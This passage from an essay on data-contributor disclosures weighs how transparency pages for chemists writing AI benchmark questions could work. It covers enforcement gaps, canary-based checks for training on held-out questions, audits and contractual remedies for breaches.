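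A project that collects training data would use the same headings but need different answers. The permitted uses might be "training any of Company A's models, now or later", and under withdrawal the project would have to tell contributors that they can't get their work back out of a trained model. If a vendor makes data before it has a buyer, the page could list the types of customer the vendor will and won't sell to. The vendor should attach the page to the dataset so that each buyer knows what the contributors agreed to.

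### Would the page achieve anything?

Shen and colleagues identify three ways in which rules on data transparency fail, and each is a useful test of the page.

The first is a specification gap, where a rule asks for information that doesn't serve the rule's purpose. For example, OpenAI's statement under California's training-data law says it uses information that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate". This may be accurate, but no expert could identify her own project from it.

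The chemistry page is better because each entry helps chemists make a particular decision. A chemist who won't work for Company A needs to know the company's name, one who objects to military work needs to know its customers, and one who worries about the pace of AI needs to know the permitted uses.

But a chemist who wants a fair price still doesn't know what Company A pays Vendor B. The disclosure could include that figure in one more line, though vendors would resist because it would reveal their margin. If she could have only the figure or the client's name, the name would probably be more useful, since she would at least know how much the buyer can afford.

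An enforcement gap exists when nobody checks whether the disclosed information is true. Shen and colleagues compare AI disclosures to American food labels. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration tested random samples and found that 48 per cent of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency later stopped this kind of sampling, and from 1998 to 2008 it obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

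California's training-data law may be even harder to enforce. The legislature didn't assign it to an agency, and the state's general law on unfair competition limits civil penalties to $2,500 per violation. Private parties can't claim those penalties and can sue only if the failure to disclose cost them money, so a chemist who received her full fee might have nothing to claim. The page therefore needs its own penalty and has to let contributors talk to the authorities and to one another.

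Companies may also fight public disclosure in court. xAI sued to block the California law, arguing that it forces developers to reveal trade secrets and violates their freedom of speech. Those arguments are much weaker against a page sent only to 40 people who have signed an NDA.

The last problem is an impact gap, which occurs when accurate information changes nothing. American home buyers can face 50 different disclosure forms, and Shen and colleagues report that these do not curb predatory lending. A one-page disclosure is easier to read, but it won't help a chemist who needs the money if every vendor offers the same terms.

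Clients might also respond by claiming permission for everything. After the United States required food labels to declare sesame, more products listed it, because manufacturers were less likely to get into trouble for declaring too much than too little. Company A's lawyers might likewise reserve the right to train on the questions and resell them, even if the company had no plans to do either.

Separate prices would discourage this. Vendor B could charge $600 for a question that Company A may use only for evaluation and $1,000 for one that it may also train on. A client with no plans to train would then save $80,000 on 200 questions by giving up the right to train on them, and chemists could decide whether the extra $400 was worth it.

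Shen and colleagues also recommend designing disclosures for people who can interpret them on the public's behalf, such as journalists, academics and non-profits. A chemists' society or a union could collect these pages from many vendors, compare the terms and warn members about the worst ones. Contributors would need permission to share the pages, perhaps with the client's name removed until the client is publicly known.

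### Who could check a promise not to train?

Company A can most easily check whether a chemist's question was in the training data, because it has that data. The chemist can't establish this by asking the model to recite her question. As Shen and colleagues explain, a model may have memorised a text without reproducing it on request. It can also complete a passage word for word without having been trained on it, by combining similar fragments.

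Vendor B could compare the model's scores on the 150 questions that Company A has with its scores on the 50 that Company A doesn't have. But if the model solves about half of each set, the standard error of the difference is √(0.25/150 + 0.25/50), or about 8 percentage points. The gap would have to reach about 16 points before anyone could be reasonably confident that it wasn't due to chance, and training on the questions might raise the model's score by less than that.

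A better test would use canaries, which are unusual details planted in data to reveal whether a model was trained on it. In each of the 150 questions, Vendor B could add an irrelevant label, chosen at random from ten, to a flask. Later it would show Company A's released model each question with the label missing and ask which of the ten belonged there. A model that had never seen the questions would get about 15 right by luck, and its chance of getting 30 or more right would be less than 1 in 5,000.

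If the chemists who check the questions received copies with different labels, Vendor B could also tell whether the model had learned from Company A's copy or from someone else's leak. But it couldn't tell whether Company A had trained on the questions deliberately. For example, an engineer might have tested a model through an ordinary company account, and the company might later have trained on the stored conversations.

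The test can also miss training that did happen. Company A could remove the labels or rewrite the questions, and a model rewarded for correct answers might learn the chemistry without remembering the flask. Passing the test therefore wouldn't prove that Company A had kept its promise.

An independent auditor could inspect the training data directly. In one lawsuit against OpenAI, an American court let the owners of some data inspect what the company had trained on. A search for matching phrases would miss paraphrases and translations, so the auditor would need to look for questions with the same meaning. The auditor would also need to examine records of who had opened the files.

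Cryptography may eventually make audits less intrusive. A developer would publish a digital fingerprint of its training data beforehand, then prove that each step of training used only that data. But changing a single word changes the fingerprint, so the method can't detect a rewritten question. Shen and colleagues treat this as a subject for further research, and current methods would be expensive for a large model.

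Keeping the questions from the client is more reliable than any of these checks. Company A can't train on the 50 questions that Vendor B holds back unless they leak, perhaps through the service that Vendor B uses for testing. Holding back all 200 would protect the chemists better, but Company A would then have to pay Vendor B for every test and might not want the questions.

### What should happen after a breach?

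If Company A trains on the questions, nobody can simply remove them from the model. Developers can try to make a model "unlearn" material, but Shen and colleagues note that this doesn't guarantee any change in its output. Retraining without the questions would work, but it could cost far more than the 200 questions did, and few courts would be likely to order it for a few chemists.

A fixed payment is more realistic. At $3,000 a question, a breach affecting all 150 questions would cost Company A $450,000, almost four times the $120,000 it paid the authors. The contract has to set the amount in advance, because a chemist would struggle to prove how much she had lost. The amount also has to be defensible, since courts may refuse to enforce a sum out of all proportion to the interest it protects.

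For a large AI developer, $450,000 is a weak deterrent, so the duty to tell every author may matter more. The chemists could refuse to work for Company A again and, once its name was public, explain why. Vendor B should also withdraw any scores it has published for the affected questions, because readers would otherwise take the scores as evidence of skill.

Vendor B may be reluctant to accuse a client that provides much of its income, so the page lets the chemists enforce the terms themselves. Without such a clause, only the two companies that signed the main contract might be able to enforce the promise. In English law, the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 lets an outsider enforce a contract that expressly gives them the right. Elsewhere, Company A could achieve the same result by signing the page with each chemist.

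The chemists would still have to show that a breach had happened, using evidence that Company A controls. The contract could require Company A to open its training records to an auditor whom both sides had chosen in advance if a released model identified 30 or more of the 150 flask labels. If Company A refused, it would owe the full payment.
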